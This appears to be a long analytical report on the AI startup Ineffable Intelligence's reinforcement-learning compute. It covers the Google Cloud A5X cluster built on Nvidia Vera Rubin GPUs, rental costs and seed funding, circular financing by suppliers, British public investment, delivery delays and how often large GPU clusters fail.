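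Google built Virgo from switches with many ports, so two layers of them can connect a whole data center and each message passes through few switches. The network has enough capacity for all the accelerators to send at full speed at once. Google also split it into several independent planes, so a fault in one does not bring down the others. It added software that looks for slow or frozen machines, because a single one can hold up a synchronised job running on thousands of chips. Siman-Tov and Singh report 40% less delay than in the previous network and up to four times the bandwidth per chip, but both figures are for TPUs.

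With Virgo, an A5X cluster can have up to 80,000 GPUs in a single data center and up to 960,000 across several sites, according to Vahdat and Lohmeyer. The single-site maximum is about 1,100 racks, and the multi-site maximum is twelve times that. Nvidia calculates that 100 megawatts can power 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which comes to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU and 180 kilowatts per rack, including everything the data center needs to run them. At that rate, 80,000 GPUs would draw 200 megawatts and 960,000 would draw 2.4 gigawatts. ServeTheHome noted, when Nvidia presented its 100-megawatt figures at the Hot Chips conference, that the figures assume a data center that follows Nvidia's design. Google's data centers may need more or less power.

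If Ineffable outgrew one site, RL would be easier to spread across several sites than pretraining. Actors do not need to exchange anything with one another, so groups of them could run in another city, though their rollouts would be somewhat staler.

The size of a single A5X instance is less clear, because Google Cloud's public list of GPU machines did not yet include A5X at the end of October. An A4X Max instance has four GPUs, and 18 instances make up a rack. If A5X follows the same pattern, the "first A5X instance" that Nvidia reported running for Ineffable in July may have had as few as four GPUs.

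### Where the "10x" comes from

When Google announced A5X in April, Nvidia said the racks inside it offered "up to 10x lower inference cost per token" and ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the prior generation. Nvidia repeated both claims in its July post about Ineffable. According to the small print on the product page, Nvidia compared the two generations on a language model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. The older machine was a GB200, although Nvidia had released the GB300 in between.

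The cloud company CoreWeave ran its own test in July on another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and also measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on GB200. The size of the lead depends on whether the machine is answering many users slowly or a few users fast. Ibarra and colleagues found that the tenfold lead holds at about 150 tokens a second for each user and against GB200 results from 2025. At low speeds, the lead over the same results is less than threefold.

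Software for the older machines has also improved since 2025. Compared with GB300 results from July 2026, Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at 200. At 300 it produces 5.4 times as many, but only because GB300 can barely run that fast.

CoreWeave's test has other limits, some of which put Rubin at a disadvantage. It used a pre-production rack with no network beyond it, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the numbers themselves. But they expect Rubin's software to improve as Blackwell's did, and they think larger models and longer texts would suit Rubin better than this test did.

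Nvidia separately claims that training on Vera Rubin takes a quarter as many GPUs as training on GB200. That figure is a projection for pretraining, which Ineffable intends to skip, and it assumes a language model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens in a month.

### How much of the gain carries over to RL

The inference results have some bearing on RL, because an actor that picks actions with a large network does much the same work as a machine answering users. But the usual goal in RL is to produce the most experience for the money, which favours many slow rollouts over a few fast ones. At those lower speeds, Rubin's lead over GB300 is closer to twofold than tenfold. Its lead at higher speeds would help with the few very long rollouts that hold up the rest of the cluster.

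Generating actions is also only one part of the cycle. Suppose that generation takes a share g of the time, the environment a share e and learning a share l, one after the other, and that new hardware speeds them up by factors G, E and L. The whole cycle then speeds up by

S = 1 / (g/G + e/E + l/L)

The shares used here, g = 0.6, e = 0.2 and l = 0.2, are invented but plausible. With Nvidia's most favourable numbers, G = 10 and L = 4, and no change in the environment's speed, S is 3.2. With G = 2, the lead over GB300 in generation, and L = 2.3, the gain in arithmetic, S is 1.7. If the Vera CPU also ran the environment twice as fast, S would rise to about 2.1.

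Rubin's higher cost reduces its advantage further. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its operator $3.57 an hour, against $2.36 for a GB300. These are ownership costs, not rental prices, but if rental prices differed by the same ratio, a 1.7-fold gain in speed would yield only about 13% more training per dollar. The time GPUs spend waiting during RL would also waste about 50% more money per hour on a Rubin than on a GB300.

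NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin gives large-scale RL "significantly more intelligence per dollar" than earlier systems, but offers no RL measurements to support this. A company that trains with RL has good reason to want Rubin for its memory bandwidth and links, but no reason to expect a tenfold gain.

### Why Nvidia's chips and not Google's

Google's obvious alternative to the Nvidia GPUs was its own TPU 8i, which it markets for inference and RL. According to Vahdat and Lohmeyer, the chip has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the same as a Rubin GPU, and 384 megabytes of much faster on-chip memory, three times as much as its predecessor. Each chip exchanges 19.2 terabits (2.4 terabytes) a second with its neighbours, somewhat less than NVLink's 3 terabytes. Google also shortened the paths between chips and added a circuit for operations in which many chips combine their results. Google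 promises 80% better performance per dollar for inference than the previous TPU.

The chip addresses the right problems for RL, and Silver knows TPUs well because he used thousands of them for AlphaZero. But he has not said publicly why he prefers GPUs, so any explanation is an inference.

The most convincing reason to choose GPUs is their flexibility. Nvidia has said that Ineffable may need new kinds of model, so Ineffable's researchers have reason to prefer a chip that runs almost anything. Much AI research uses PyTorch, a software library that routinely runs on Nvidia's GPUs. In April, Google's full support for PyTorch on TPUs was still in preview with selected customers. GPUs can also draw images and simulate physics, which would be useful if the environment is a detailed artificial world.

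Bargaining power may also have influenced the choice. A company that writes its software for Nvidia's GPUs can run it on many clouds, whereas moving from TPUs to another supplier's chips would mean rewriting some of it. Nvidia has also invested in Ineffable, which gives both companies another reason to work together. Earlier availability is a weaker explanation for choosing Vera Rubin, because in April Google promised TPU 8i "soon" and Vera Rubin later in the year.

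Ineffable appears to have chosen its chips before its cloud provider, since its engineering collaboration with Nvidia became public in May, about a month before the agreement with Google. Engineers from Ineffable and Nvidia are working out how to build a pipeline that can keep a large RL system supplied with experience. They began on Grace Blackwell, the generation that includes GB200 and GB300, and planned to be among the first to try Vera Rubin. Nvidia also wants to learn what hardware and software it will need if AI developers move from human data to simulation. Nvidia has not disclosed how many engineers are involved, how long the work will last or who will own the results.

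Ineffable probably lost little work by starting on the older machines. Ibarra and colleagues explain that Rubin can run low-level programs written for Blackwell, though reaching full speed still takes tuning. In the previous change of generation, from Hopper to Blackwell, engineers had to rewrite such programs from scratch. Rubin's compatibility with Blackwell programs fits Espeholt's remark in July that Ineffable was "up and running almost immediately" on Vera Rubin.

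According to the June release, Ineffable has committed to a large A5X cluster, but it could still rent TPUs from Google for part of the work, such as running actors.

### Why Google Cloud and not another supplier

Silver's stated reasons concern the system around the chips. In the June release he said that frontier training needs "a sophisticated orchestration of hardware and software" as well as raw computing power. He said that Ineffable had "evaluated the space" and found Google Cloud the best fit for its RL infrastructure, and that it was building a "resilient and scalable environment". He did not say which other suppliers the company considered or how it compared them.

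Google Cloud draws the same contrast more sharply, between its AI Hypercomputer and a "box of chips", meaning rented GPUs and little else. The difference is smaller than Google implies, because A5X is bare metal, so Ineffable's engineers deal directly with Nvidia's hardware much as they would under a plain rental. Google adds the network between racks, the storage, and software for scheduling jobs and managing sandboxes.

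Some of these additions are more useful to an RL company than others. Google's fastest shared file system can deliver 10 terabytes a second, which helps most when a cluster reads an enormous dataset. Ineffable has no such dataset and would use storage mainly to save its policies and perhaps old rollouts. Sandbox management matters only if Ineffable's agents run programs of their own. The network and the scheduling software are useful either way.

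A plain rental would probably be cheaper, and Ineffable could manage with one better than most young companies because Espeholt has built large RL systems before. But his team would have to deal with every broken link and frozen machine that Google would otherwise handle. For a small company in a hurry, that is a good argument for the integrated system.

Other large clouds offer much the same combination as Google. According to Nvidia, CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius had Vera Rubin racks running by July. The racks are the same, so a customer would choose among these clouds by network, software, price and delivery date. CoreWeave was the first AI cloud to get a Vera Rubin rack working and had published measurements from it. It connects its racks with Nvidia's Spectrum-X network, which, like Virgo, has several independent planes and enough capacity for all the GPUs to send at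 once. Nebius had received its first rack in Finland, which might appeal to a European company. Neither CoreWeave nor Nebius owns an AI laboratory like Google DeepMind. Google's ownership of DeepMind does not deter every rival, though, since OpenAI runs some of ChatGPT on Nvidia machines that it rents from Google Cloud.

Google also had an earlier customer for RL on Nvidia's chips, Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Its Tinker service lets customers adapt existing models through RL and other training. It runs on A4X Max machines, and Vahdat and Lohmeyer report that Google's infrastructure made its training and serving more than twice as fast. They don't give a baseline, so we can't conclude from this that Google is better than CoreWeave or Microsoft.

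The comparison with Ineffable is useful because both companies do RL on GPUs in Google's data centers, so Google has practical experience of the waiting, policy transfers and uneven rollouts that Ineffable will face. It is limited because Tinker starts from pretrained models and serves many customers, so one customer's job can run while another's is waiting. A single large superlearner would have the cluster to itself.

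In August, Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's AI investment fund, announced that it was backing Ineffable and giving startups, including Ineffable, access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. It did not name the machines or say how much time Ineffable would get. Researchers usually have to share public supercomputers, so these are unlikely to replace a dedicated cluster for a months-long training run. They could be useful for smaller experiments, especially while the company waits for its A5X racks. The offer is further evidence that Google is not Ineffable's exclusive supplier.

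## Paying for the cluster

Ineffable has nothing to sell yet, so it has to pay Google for the cluster with its investors' money. On 27 April 2026, seven weeks before the cloud agreement, it announced a seed round of $1.1 billion, the largest in European history. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, names the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners as the lead investors. It gives a "post-money" valuation of $5.1 billion, which includes the new cash, so the investors valued the company at $4 billion before the investment. If all the money went into new shares, the buyers now own about 22% of Ineffable.

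The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank that took part in the round, gives the fullest public list of the other investors: Nvidia, Google, Index, EQT, Evantic, Flying Fish, DST Global and BOND. The British government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested. Of these investors, only the Bank has disclosed how much it put in ($20 million). The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* puts Nvidia's contribution at $250 million or more but gives no source, and Quartz (2026) repeats the number, crediting The Next Web. If the figure is right, Nvidia supplied at least 23% of the round and owns about 5% of Ineffable.

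Flying Fish, by far the least known of the private investors, was the first to invest. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the firm, approached Silver in early 2024, Kahn reports, partly so that Flying Fish could invest if he ever left DeepMind. Gorham also helped to secure the Google Cloud agreement, and now works at Ineffable on "compute, fundraising, and operations". It makes sense for one person to handle both compute and fundraising, because renting compute is probably the company's largest expense.

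A valuation of $5.1 billion for a company without a product or revenue was not unusual in 2026. Advanced Machine Intelligence, AI pioneer Yann LeCun's Paris startup, was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had reached a valuation of $32 billion a year earlier, also without a product.

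Investors can pay such prices without expecting the method to work. A 1% chance of a company worth $510 billion would justify paying $5.1 billion, ignoring delay and dilution from shares sold later. Huang and Lin of Sequoia called the bet "genuinely contrarian" and the timeline uncertain.

### What $1.1 billion rents

The yearly rent for a cluster is the number of GPUs, times the 8,760 hours in a year, times the hourly price of one GPU:

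annual rent = N × 8,760 × p

At an illustrative price of $5 per GPU per hour, 10,000 GPUs (about 139 racks) would cost $438 million a year, and the whole seed round would pay for two and a half years. The 80,000 GPUs that A5X allows at one site would cost $3.5 billion a year and use up the round in less than four months.

Real prices are currently higher. Market reports from late November and early December 2026 quote widely different rents for the older Blackwell GPUs. Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026) gives two hourly prices for the B200, the GPU in Nvidia's GB200 racks: $6.62 from SemiAnalysis and $8.92 from the index provider Ornn. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the B200 at $9.52 and the newer B300 at $10.85.

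A Rubin GPU should cost more than either. SemiAnalysis estimates its ownership cost at $3.57 an hour, about 50% more than a GB300's. Raising the B300's rental price by the same proportion gives a high estimate of about $16.40 an hour for Vera Rubin. The low estimate is $3.57, since Google would lose money by charging less.

| Price per GPU-hour | Basis | 10,000 GPUs for a year | $1.1 billion lasts | 80,000 GPUs for a year |
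|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.57 | Estimated cost of owning a Rubin GPU | $313 million | 3.5 years | $2.5 billion |
| $5.00 | Illustration | $438 million | 2.5 years | $3.5 billion |
| $6.62 | B200, lower index | $580 million | 1.9 years | $4.6 billion |
| $8.92 | B200, higher index | $781 million | 1.4 years | $6.3 billion |
| $10.85 | B300 | $950 million | 1.2 years | $7.6 billion |
| $16.40 | B300, raised by Rubin's extra cost | $1.44 billion | 9 months | $11.5 billion |

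Ineffable's price probably belongs in the upper half of the table. Renting a B300 costs more than four times what SemiAnalysis estimates it costs to own a GB300, so customers who rent at short notice are paying mostly for scarcity. A provider that signs a large customer for several years can accept much less because it doesn't have to worry about machines sitting idle.

Offers for whole racks vary even more than the indexes. The rental company Spheron found GB200 racks for $10.50 to $27 per GPU-hour in March. The lowest price in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* was $6.22 for a GB200 and $4.31 for the newer and faster GB300. A list on which the better chip is cheaper reflects a few odd offers and is little help in estimating what thousands of GPUs would cost.

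Ineffable was also looking for GPUs during a shortage. In the spring, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's cloud, even though Amazon could take the machines back. Some large providers had stopped renting out single machines, and customers renting H100s, a chip two generations older than Rubin, were renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. A famous founder could expect better terms than most customers, but would still have to pay a high price.

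The same formula, turned round, gives the size of cluster that the company can afford. Suppose that 80% of the round goes on GPUs, with the rest for salaries, storage and CPU machines, and that the money has to last two years. The number of GPUs is then

N = 0.8 × $1.1 billion / (2 × 8,760 × p)

This comes to about 14,000 GPUs at $3.57, 10,000 at $5 and 4,600 at $10.85, or between 64 and 195 racks. The largest cluster would be less than a fifth of the single-site maximum. If "one of the largest clusters of A5X" means a much bigger cluster, Ineffable must be counting on another funding round, a very low price or building the cluster up over several years.

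Another funding round could substantially dilute the current shareholders. To rent 80,000 GPUs for a year at $5 an hour each, the company would have to raise about $3.5 billion, more than two thirds of its current valuation. If new investors put in that amount at the April valuation, they would own 41% of the company afterwards.

Rented GPUs cost the same whether they are idle or busy. At a duty cycle of 40%, where Google's engineers began in the tests described earlier, $263 million of a $438 million rent would pay for idle GPUs. At the 70% they reached, that amount would fall to $131 million, so for a company with a fixed sum in the bank, better scheduling is worth about as much as a large discount.

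### Suppliers as shareholders

Google and Nvidia both own part of Ineffable and both profit when it rents machines. The usual name for this is circular financing, and here the circle has four steps:

1. Nvidia and Google buy shares in Ineffable.
2. Ineffable pays Google Cloud to use A5X machines.
3. Google buys the Vera Rubin racks inside those machines from Nvidia.
4. Both suppliers record sales, which support their share prices and leave them with more to invest in the next startup.

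A hypothetical example with a single supplier shows how this affects the accounts. The supplier invests $100 million in a startup, which spends all of it on computing that costs the supplier $60 million to provide. The supplier gets its $100 million back, so its net cost is $60 million, but it reports $100 million in sales, a $40 million profit and a shareholding worth $100 million. If the startup succeeds, the supplier has bought its shares at a 40% discount. If the startup fails, the supplier writes the shares down to zero and has lost $60 million, but the sales remain in the accounts for the year it made them.

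The main objection is that shareholders treat sales as evidence that customers want a product enough to pay for it, and this evidence is much weaker when the supplier provided the money. The arrangement also concentrates losses, because Google would lose both a customer and an investment if Ineffable failed. Nvidia also owns shares in LeCun's company, and Thinking Machines Lab has a multibillion-dollar cloud agreement with Google, so a general loss of faith in young laboratories could hurt the two suppliers through several deals at once.

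Circular financing also makes the customer's choices harder to interpret. According to The Next Web, the press reported in February that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were all in talks to invest. Google and Microsoft both rent out Vera Rubin machines, but only Google appears in the Bank's list of investors, and Google got the contract. This is consistent with the investment and the contract coming as a package, but also with Silver simply finding Google the best fit, as he said in June.

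Defenders of such deals can reply that the customer is getting real computing that it needs. Given the shortage in the spring, Google could probably have rented the same racks to someone else, unlike in a sham sale, which produces revenue from goods nobody wants. A supplier that takes shares also accepts some of the risk of an untested idea. Nvidia gains from the joint engineering work as well.

The defence is stronger in this case. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and neither sells chips or computing. Even if Google had matched Nvidia's reported $250 million, more than half the money would have come from investors with no hardware to sell. The sums are also tiny by industry standards. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that four of the largest American technology companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion this year, mostly on data centers and chips. If Ineffable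 paid its entire seed round to Google within a year, that would be about 0.15% of their planned spending. The objection applies more strongly to the whole pattern of such investments than to this one.

Undisclosed facts could change this judgement. Google has not disclosed the size of its stake, and Nvidia has not confirmed the figure reported in the press. No one has said whether either investment depended on an order for machines, or whether Google paid partly in cloud credits, which are vouchers for computing. Credits would make the financing much more circular, because Ineffable could spend them only with Google. They might also be worth less than their stated value. If Google counted $300 million of credits at a list price of $10 an hour, but Ineffable could have negotiated $5, the credits would buy only as much computing as $150 million in cash.

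### Falling shares and rising rents

Investors became more nervous about AI in the months after the deal. Chinese shares fell first. By late October the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology companies, had fallen about 40% from its midyear peak, erasing roughly $480 billion of market value. The broader CSI 300 had its worst month in more than a decade. Сизов describes American markets as turbulent too by early December, after scandals at Nvidia and new restrictions on supplying advanced chips to data centers that serve Chinese users. Researchers at one investment bank think the restrictions could cut Nvidia's sales by as much as $66 billion next year.

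GPU rents rose while shares fell. Ornn's rental price for a B200 rose by 40% in three months, and SemiAnalysis's by 20%. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents have risen this year while the price of AI tokens, the units in which developers sell their models' output, has fallen. This combination squeezes companies that sell tokens. Ineffable sells none, so only the higher rents affect it.

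There are early signs of relief. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, an issue of an industry newsletter, that SpaceX has cut its rental price for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 an hour to about $11 and that Anthropic has returned some chips. The new restrictions may also free machines that Chinese companies had been using. The head of one small cloud company told TechCrunch that perhaps a gigawatt of computing would return to the market, which he considered a lot but not enough to cause a glut.

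None of this affects the money Ineffable already has. A fall in share prices would hurt it when it next needs to raise money, probably in 2027 or 2028 on the figures above. By then Nvidia might have less to invest, and other investors might want to see results before valuing the company at $5 billion on its founder's reputation. The effect of rents depends on the contract. If Ineffable fixed its price in June, it has avoided the autumn's increases, but it would also keep paying that price in a glut.

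### The British state's share

The British Business Bank invested its $20 million through a commercial subsidiary, British Patient Capital. The investment made up 1.8% of the round and bought about 0.4% of the company. On the same day, the UK government announced a second investment, from the Sovereign AI Fund, in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. The government treats the amount as commercially sensitive but says the fund typically invests between £1 million and £10 million.

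These sums are small compared with the rent. At $5 an hour each, 10,000 GPUs cost $1.2 million a day, so the Bank's money would run them for 17 days. Another £10 million, about $13.5 million, would add 11 more. The whole Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million, as Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* reports. Spending all of it on this cluster would run the machines for about 18 months.

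Besides investing, the fund offers the companies it supports visa decisions within one working day, up to ten free visas, and time on public supercomputers, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). The visas may be worth more than the investment to a laboratory that competes for a few hundred specialists worldwide. The government is also considering acting as an early customer for British AI startups through research contracts of up to £5 million each, but Ineffable would first need something to deliver.

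Ministers justify the spending on grounds of sovereignty. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that Britain should be an "AI maker" and not just an "AI taker", and her department called sovereign AI essential to national security and economic power. The reasoning is that if AI becomes as important as its developers expect, a country that only buys it will have to accept other countries' prices and rules, while a country with its own leading laboratory will have expertise, tax revenue and some say in how its people use the technology.

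Ineffable gives Britain some of this. Its headquarters and research leaders are in London, and those researchers will keep what they learn about training a superlearner whichever cloud they rent. Hardly any country could offer a fully domestic alternative, since even the large American laboratories depend heavily on a few chip designers. Britain has £500 million to spend, and backing researchers is a more realistic use of it than trying to compete with Nvidia.

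But the company would depend on the United States at almost every other level. Muvija M of Reuters describes both lead investors as American. Nvidia designs the chips, and Google owns the machines. The Next Web wrote in June that policymakers like to point to a homegrown laboratory "even if the compute underneath it is American-supplied". The new restrictions on China apply even to companies that rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which shows the risk of such dependence. Britain is a close ally and has no reason to expect similar treatment. Still, the US government could cut off a British laboratory's access to its cluster by changing a rule, and the British government could not restore it.

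The public stake gives the government little control over the company either. A holding of well under 1% carries almost no weight in a vote, and neither public investor has announced a veto over a sale or a move abroad. Google bought DeepMind, another London startup, in 2014. If an American company offered to buy Ineffable, the government would have to rely on its general powers over foreign takeovers, which don't depend on its having invested.

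The money probably also did not affect where Silver built his company. Josephine Kant, who runs the fund's investments, says its job is to make sure such founders "never have to choose" between their ambition and their home. But Silver already lived and taught in London, and if the fund kept to its usual limit, private investors supplied about 97% of the round. The public investment is easier to defend as a cheap stake in a promising company, with some useful help with visas, than as a step towards British independence in AI.

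## Getting the cluster delivered and running

In June 2026 Ineffable agreed to rent Google's A5X machines, which were not yet on the market. Google had announced them in April for release later that year. By early December Nvidia was selling the racks used in A5X in large numbers, and other clouds were renting them out. No documentation shows whether Google has made A5X generally available or whether Ineffable has more than its first instance.

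### From the April promise to the November shipments

Two weeks after the deal, CoreWeave and Nvidia were still validating the rack, or checking that a complete machine works as designed, according to *Computing architecture redefined* (Albertson, 2026). In mid-July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, but did not address rumours of a year's delay to a later rack, the Kyber NVL144 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). A week later Nvidia announced that production was ramping up and that racks were running at several clouds, including Google's. Mitchell reports that the supply chain spans more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries, so a delay can start in many places.

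After its racks are running, a cloud provider can take months to make them available to rent. Patrizio (2026) reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that CoreWeave had racks running by July but did not offer them in its cloud until about 1 October. Amazon made Vera Rubin generally available on EC2 on 1 December, according to Buck (2026) in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*.

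On 17 November Nvidia said in its quarterly results that Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped". The Chinese outlet TMTPost reported from the same results that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, and that Nvidia called this the fastest product ramp in its history. At least four of the five already had racks running in July, so the list is weaker evidence of progress since then than the sales figures are. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That is a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the quarter.

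### Nomura's forecast

Less than two weeks after those results, the Japanese bank Nomura moved some of the year's expected deliveries into 2027.

| Nomura's forecast | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips, 2026 | 2.02 million | 1.63 million | −19% |
| NVL72 racks, 2026 | 62,000 | 60,000 | −3% |
| NVL72 racks, 2027 | 66,000 | 75,000 | +14% |

The first two rows are compatible. The 1.63 million Rubin chips would fill at most about 22,600 racks of 72, so most of the 60,000 racks must hold older Blackwell GPUs, which Nvidia also sells in NVL72 racks. For a customer waiting for Rubin, the relevant figure is the 19% cut, or 390,000 chips, which would have filled about 5,400 racks.

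EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) gives three causes for the delay. Too many of the new HBM4 memory stacks have manufacturing defects. The chipmaker TSMC has too little capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a GPU to its memory. The denser Rubin systems are also harder to cool.

A rack cannot ship until every part has arrived, so the scarcest part determines how quickly racks ship. 杨 (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, gives an example from the same forecast. TSMC should have enough packaging capacity for about 2 million wafers in 2027, but Nomura expects only 1.81 million because memory, CPUs and circuit boards will run short. 杨 reads the revision as a change in timing, and the combined forecast for the two years supports this, having risen from 128,000 racks to 135,000. The revision also does not contradict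 Nvidia, because a product can ramp up faster than any before it and still fall short of a bank's forecast.

The 64 to 195 racks that Ineffable's seed round could plausibly pay for are less than 1% of the Rubin racks possible in 2026 under Nomura's estimate. Even after the cut, there are easily enough racks for Ineffable, so its delivery date depends on how many Google gets and which customers Google serves first.

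Many users compete for Google's machines. EconoTimes reports that Google already rents about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX and, according to Elon Musk, wants more capacity. Nomura thinks that SpaceX and the neoclouds, young companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, could take 55% to 60% of Nvidia's racks in 2027. That would leave 30,000 to 34,000 racks for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and all other buyers. Google could easily fill a small customer's order from that supply, or put it off in favour of larger ones. Ineffable has some protection against delay, since Google owns shares in it and has used it to advertise A5X.

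If Ineffable ordered 10,000 GPUs and half of them came three months late, it would lose about 11 million GPU-hours, an eighth of what the full cluster provides in a year. If the rent started only on delivery, the company would keep the money for later, but it would still pay salaries and would have less to show investors at its next funding round. The delay would hurt less early in the project, when researchers are still testing ideas on small groups of machines and can use Grace Blackwell.

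### What is known about A5X and Ineffable's cluster

第一财经's *英伟达：谷歌云计划将Vera Rubin基础设施扩展至96万块Rubin GPU* (2026) gives 21 October as the date of Nvidia's announcement that A5X would go on general sale in November. No documented statement from either company confirms that it did. The entry for new rentable machines in Google's *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026) covers a storage computer called Z4M, not A5X. Google may have started selling A5X with little publicity or to selected customers first, or the release may be some weeks late.

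No one has said that Ineffable's cluster is running, but the October announcement suggests that the company had moved beyond a first test. Компьютерное Обозрение describes the company as using A5X to build superlearners, and quotes Silver as saying that the fast connection between Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs lets it take its research to a new level. His remark also hints that Ineffable runs at least some of its environments on the CPUs inside the racks. But a few racks, or even one, would be enough to justify the remark.

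By October, Ineffable was no longer the only company using A5X instances. The advertising group WPP had run a demonstration on a single instance, using software that had previously needed a cluster.

### Testing the machines and moving the software

When racks arrive, the operator has to find faulty parts before they can interrupt a long training run. Neither Google nor Ineffable has described its acceptance tests, but operators generally start with single parts and work up to the whole cluster. Technicians first check the power supply and, in a liquid-cooled system like A5X, look for leaks. They then run every GPU at full load for hours or days, because electronics fail most often when they are new. Next they measure the links inside each rack and the network between racks. Finally they run a training job whose correct result and normal speed they already know.

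The last test can reveal parts that work but are slow enough to hold up every learner in a shared job. If one GPU in a thousand were slow, a group of 1,667 learners would have an 81% chance of including at least one slow GPU. A slow actor is much less of a problem because it only produces fewer rollouts.

On bare-metal machines such as A5X, the customer also has to test its own software. Ineffable's programs for Grace Blackwell should run on Rubin, but its engineers have to check that the programs learn equally well there. This is harder in RL than in pretraining because two RL runs of the same program can end with quite different scores by chance. The engineers therefore have to repeat the run several times on each system.

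They also have to check that actors and learners compute the same action probabilities. Different chips or number formats can give slightly different results, even with identical copies of the policy. V-trace would treat the difference as staleness. If the learners consistently gave the chosen actions 2% less probability than the actors did, the product of the weights over 50 steps would fall from 1 to 0.36, and the system would discard much of its fresh experience. A company that used old Blackwell machines as actors and Rubin machines as learners would have to watch for this.

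### How often a large cluster breaks down

Meta published unusually detailed failure figures for a large training run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, and another 47 times for planned work such as updating the machines. Meta traced roughly 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory faults 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

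The run used about 21.2 million GPU-hours, which is one unexpected stop for every 50,700. At that rate a single GPU would cause a stop once in nearly six years. If GPUs fail independently and any failure stops the job, the average time between stops is inversely proportional to their number:

M = 50,700 hours / N

On 10,000 GPUs, the job would stop every five hours on average and would have less than a 1% chance of running for a whole day without stopping.

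A laboratory limits the damage by saving checkpoints, which are copies of everything it needs to resume the run. The 50-billion-parameter policy used as an example earlier takes up 100 gigabytes. A common training method also keeps a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages, so the checkpoint is about 700 gigabytes. Google sells its Z4M storage computers partly for saving checkpoints. Each has a network connection of 400 gigabits a second, so it could receive this checkpoint in 14 seconds.

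Saving too often wastes time on copying, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If a save takes d minutes, the laboratory saves every t minutes, and a restart takes R minutes, the share of time lost is approximately

d/t + t/(2M) + R/M

The middle term reflects the fact that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when t = √(2dM), a rule John Young published in 1974. The table uses this rule with Meta's failure rate, a 14-second save and an assumed ten-minute restart.

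| GPUs in one synchronised job | Racks of 72 | Average time between stops | Best interval between saves | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 29 days | 2 h 20 min | 0.4% |
| 4,600 | 64 | 11 hours | 18 min | 4% |
| 10,000 | 139 | 5 hours | 12 min | 7% |
| 16,384 | 228 | 3.1 hours | 9 min | 10% |
| 80,000 | 1,111 | 38 minutes | 4 min | 37% |

The result for 16,384 GPUs is close to the effective training time of more than 90% that Meta reported. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) later reported a higher figure, 97%, for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. In the last row of the table, restarts account for most of the loss, so on a very large cluster, restarting faster helps more than saving faster.

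These rates are only a rough guide to Vera Rubin. The H100 is two generations older, and Meta's machines did not link 72 GPUs in one rack. Nvidia and Google have published no failure rates for A5X. Barrett and Bartoletti mention that Google Cloud earned a Gold rating in SemiAnalysis's September comparison of GPU providers, which covers reliability, but A5X was not yet on sale then. A new design is likely to fail more often in its first months than after a year of repairs and software fixes. As the first customer, Ineffable will meet many of the faults first.

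### Why reinforcement learning tolerates some failures

The table assumes that every GPU works on one synchronised job, as in pretraining. In an asynchronous RL system, only the learners do. With the division worked out earlier, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 8,300 actors and 1,700 learners. At Meta's failure rate, a fault would stop the learners about once every 30 hours instead of every five. An actor would fail about every six hours, but the system would lose only the rollouts on that machine, and the rest would keep running. Synchronous RL would lose most of this advantage over pretraining.

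Long rollouts weaken the advantage. If an actor's policy filled a whole rack and one task took three days, about one attempt in ten would fail before the end. Ineffable would then need to checkpoint its environments as well as its policy. Barrett and Bartoletti describe a tool Google sells that does part of this by saving a running program's CPU and GPU memory and restoring it on demand. Saving a detailed simulated world for thousands of actors would take far more storage than saving the policy.

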